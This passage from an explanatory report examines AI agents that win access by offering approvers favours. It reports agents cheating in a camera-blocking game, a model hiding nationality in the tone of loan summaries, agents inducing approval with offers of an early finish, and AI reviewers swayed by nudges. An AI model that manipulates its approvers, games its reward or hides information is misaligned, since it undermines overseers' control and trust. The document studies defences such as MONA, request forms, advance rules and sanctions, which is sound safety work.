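The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that agents cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA training with an ideal overseer, they never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9% of games. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn what to approve, the best version still never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9%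 of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might well have helped.

MONA can't stop an agent from offering an early finish in the same message as its request. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not solve single-step problems such as sycophancy, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives approval. It also prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. When they wrote, in early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

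They also criticise hindsight feedback. In a version of the loan experiment, the overseer based its approval on the simulated result of each summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the hidden information improved the results. Liang and colleagues use hindsight feedback to counter a different danger, an AI that makes people too optimistic about the future. Hindsight is therefore suited to countering flattering or misleading messages, while MONA is suited to countering favours that benefit the AI a week later. A developer who combined them would have to keep simulated outcomes out of MONA's approvals, or they could bring back the strategies MONA is meant to prevent.

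### Changing the request and the approver

Companies that use agents usually can't retrain them, but they can change how permission works. The simplest measure is a fixed request form. It could have fields for the exact action, the data it affects, what could go wrong, whether narrower access would be enough and when the access ends. It would have no field for compliments or remarks about the engineer's evening. A field for working time saved would let the agent report a real benefit to the company.

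A form removes only the mention of a benefit. The company would also have to make "Always" and "Never" equally convenient, and stop the agent from arguing for approval in the chat beside the form.

A second reviewer who goes home at the usual time either way gains nothing from the early finish. But checking takes this person time too, so approving without reading is just as tempting, and each reviewer may assume that the other has looked. Second reviews therefore make the most sense for permissions that could do serious damage. The company could also have engineers who approve risky access handle any repairs that night, so that they would bear a larger share of the loss.

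Expiry dates on permissions reduce the possible loss but leave the temptation, because the engineer can still enjoy a week without prompts. If the risk is the same every day, access that ends on Friday carries at most 5 working days of risk, which is 98% less than the roughly 250 days carried by access that lasts a year. Very short permissions would bring back the constant requests that tire people out.

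An automated reviewer has no free time to gain by approving an action, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. How much a reviewer prevents depends largely on what happens after it objects. In Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, the AI reviewer flagged all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, but it could only refer them to people, who approved almost half. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions the user's tasks required.

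Some systems try to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes one that learned from the decisions of 205 people and predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. Participants often granted too much or too little access, so an accurate prediction isn't necessarily a good decision. If people had given some of those approvals because of earlier offers, the system could keep granting similar access without a new offer.

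### Rules written in advance

A simple remedy for present bias is to decide in advance. Someone who would give in to a request at five o'clock on Thursday could write a rule on Monday that blocks it.

In Yan's August 2026 experiment, one group wrote such rules. Before the simulated day began, the 35 people in this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The other two groups had no rules of their own.

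| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Decided on what an AI reviewer passed on | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with an AI reviewer was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

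This result is weak evidence against the remedy, because most participants never used it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made its request. Another 16 rules were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when the agent asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. Where people had decided in advance, their rules blocked 31 of 46 unrequested actions (67%), a slightly larger share than the first group blocked case by case. But people chose which matters to decide in advance, so the same rules might not have suited everyone else.

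Naive present bias could explain why so many people chose "ask", since someone who expects to resist temptation sees no need for a binding rule. A more ordinary explanation is that the categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the agent from booking a ride to the airport that the user had asked for. However, 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would not have blocked any action they had requested, though they had no way of knowing this when they wrote the rule.

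Neither explanation accounts for the gap at the prompts, where rule-writers approved 66.8% of unrequested actions and people who decided every time approved 40.3%. Both groups decided at the moment of the request, so present bias should have affected them equally. Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for those actions, which left the more willing people to answer. That can't be the whole reason, because rule-writers blocked less even when we count the actions their rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but the experiment didn't test this. It was also a weak test of present bias, because nothing real was at stake and approving brought no real reward.

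Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting an agent message one recipient freely but making it ask before messaging new ones. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which people can cancel a reversible action. In a company, someone other than the approver can write the rules. For example, a security team can ban permanent access to customer data without having to predict which engineer will be tired when a request arrives.

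### Whether AI reviewers escape the problem

An AI reviewer doesn't want to go home, but the way a request presents its options can still influence it. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June, tested this with a game. The player chooses a basket of hidden prizes and can pay points to reveal what is inside. The researchers added nudges, such as a preselected basket or a suggestion, and compared language models with people who had played the same game. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports the main results for 14 models:

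| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A preselected basket | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
| A basket suggested at the start | 35% | Much higher for many models |
| A basket suggested after a choice | 25% | Only 7–13% for some models |
| Cheaper information about a less useful prize | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

Following a nudge isn't always a mistake. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), preselected the basket with the most prizes, which was often a good choice. Several models that always took it earned about 180 points, compared with 175 for people. The suggestion at the start is better evidence of harm, because the researchers picked the suggested basket at random. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o earned as much as people (171 points). With one at the start, people still earned 172, but no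 model earned more than 159.

These nudges offered the models no reward, so the study doesn't show that an AI reviewer would accept a favour. The AI auditors described earlier gave in less often when a request came with a hint of promotion. Together, these results suggest that an AI reviewer might refuse an open bribe but approve broad access because it was marked "recommended". In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. A person who checks a request presented this way might see nothing wrong with it.

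The game is much simpler than a permission request, and stronger models have since replaced the newest ones tested, which came from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. But the MIT Media Lab found similar effects in more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models in a realistic web shop. Product order, prices, ratings and nudges all strongly affected what the models bought, and affected people far less. The models did treat a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. A company might therefore get better decisions by giving its AI reviewer a firm rule, such as refusing any access without an expiry date, than by asking it to use its judgment.

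Extra reasoning also helped some models resist bad nudges. According to Dolan, the researchers estimate that it could make an agent 30 to 100 times more expensive to run, so a company could reserve it for requests that could do serious damage. The company could also check its reviewer cheaply by submitting the same request twice and marking a different option as recommended each time.

### Sanctions after deployment

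If an agent gained access by offering a benefit, the company can revoke that access. The company can rarely tell which approvals depended on the offer, so it is better to suspend every permission granted after an offer and ask engineers to decide again, based only on the merits of the access. They can quickly renew any access that was justified. The company should also check what the agent did while it had access, since revoking access doesn't restore deleted orders or retrieve copied data.

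Revoking an agent's permissions limits the damage but doesn't necessarily deter the agent. A model that has learned a habit usually keeps it until the developer trains a new version, so losing a permission doesn't change the habit. An agent that plans its offers might respond to the threat of losing permissions, but it might do so by hiding the offers better. To affect later behaviour, the company has to report the case to the developer, who can use it in training. The developer should keep some reported cases out of training and use them to test the new version. Otherwise, it won't know whether the model has stopped making offers or has only learned to avoid the ones used in training.

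A company could also forbid its staff to accept personal benefits in exchange for approvals, as gift rules do for officials. But if the company's own software offered an engineer an early finish, disciplining the engineer for accepting it would be unfair and would discourage others from reporting such offers.

Holding the companies behind an agent accountable is more useful, because they can change it. The developer controls how the model learns to ask for approval. The company that deploys it usually controls who approves its requests, and often how long permissions last. If the same model offers approvers benefits at every company that uses it, the cause is probably in its training. If it does so at only one, that company's instructions or prompts are more likely the cause. Contracts could require developers to report how often their agents mention benefits to approvers, and to pay for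 damage an agent does with access it gained by offering a benefit.

The penalty condition applies to companies too. If a practice earns a company $1 million and there is a 10% chance that a regulator will act, the fine has to exceed $10 million to make the practice unprofitable. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was about a tenth of one year's Prime fees, but only some of those fees depended on the disputed designs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the designs were profitable.

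A company has the strongest incentive to induce approval when it earns money from each one. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes Google's move in May 2026 towards agents that complete purchases by themselves. If a shopping agent earns its operator a commission, the operator gains whenever a customer clicks "Always" when asked to approve purchases. Requiring the operator to refund any purchase the customer regretted within a month would remove much of that gain, and no one would have to prove why the customer clicked.
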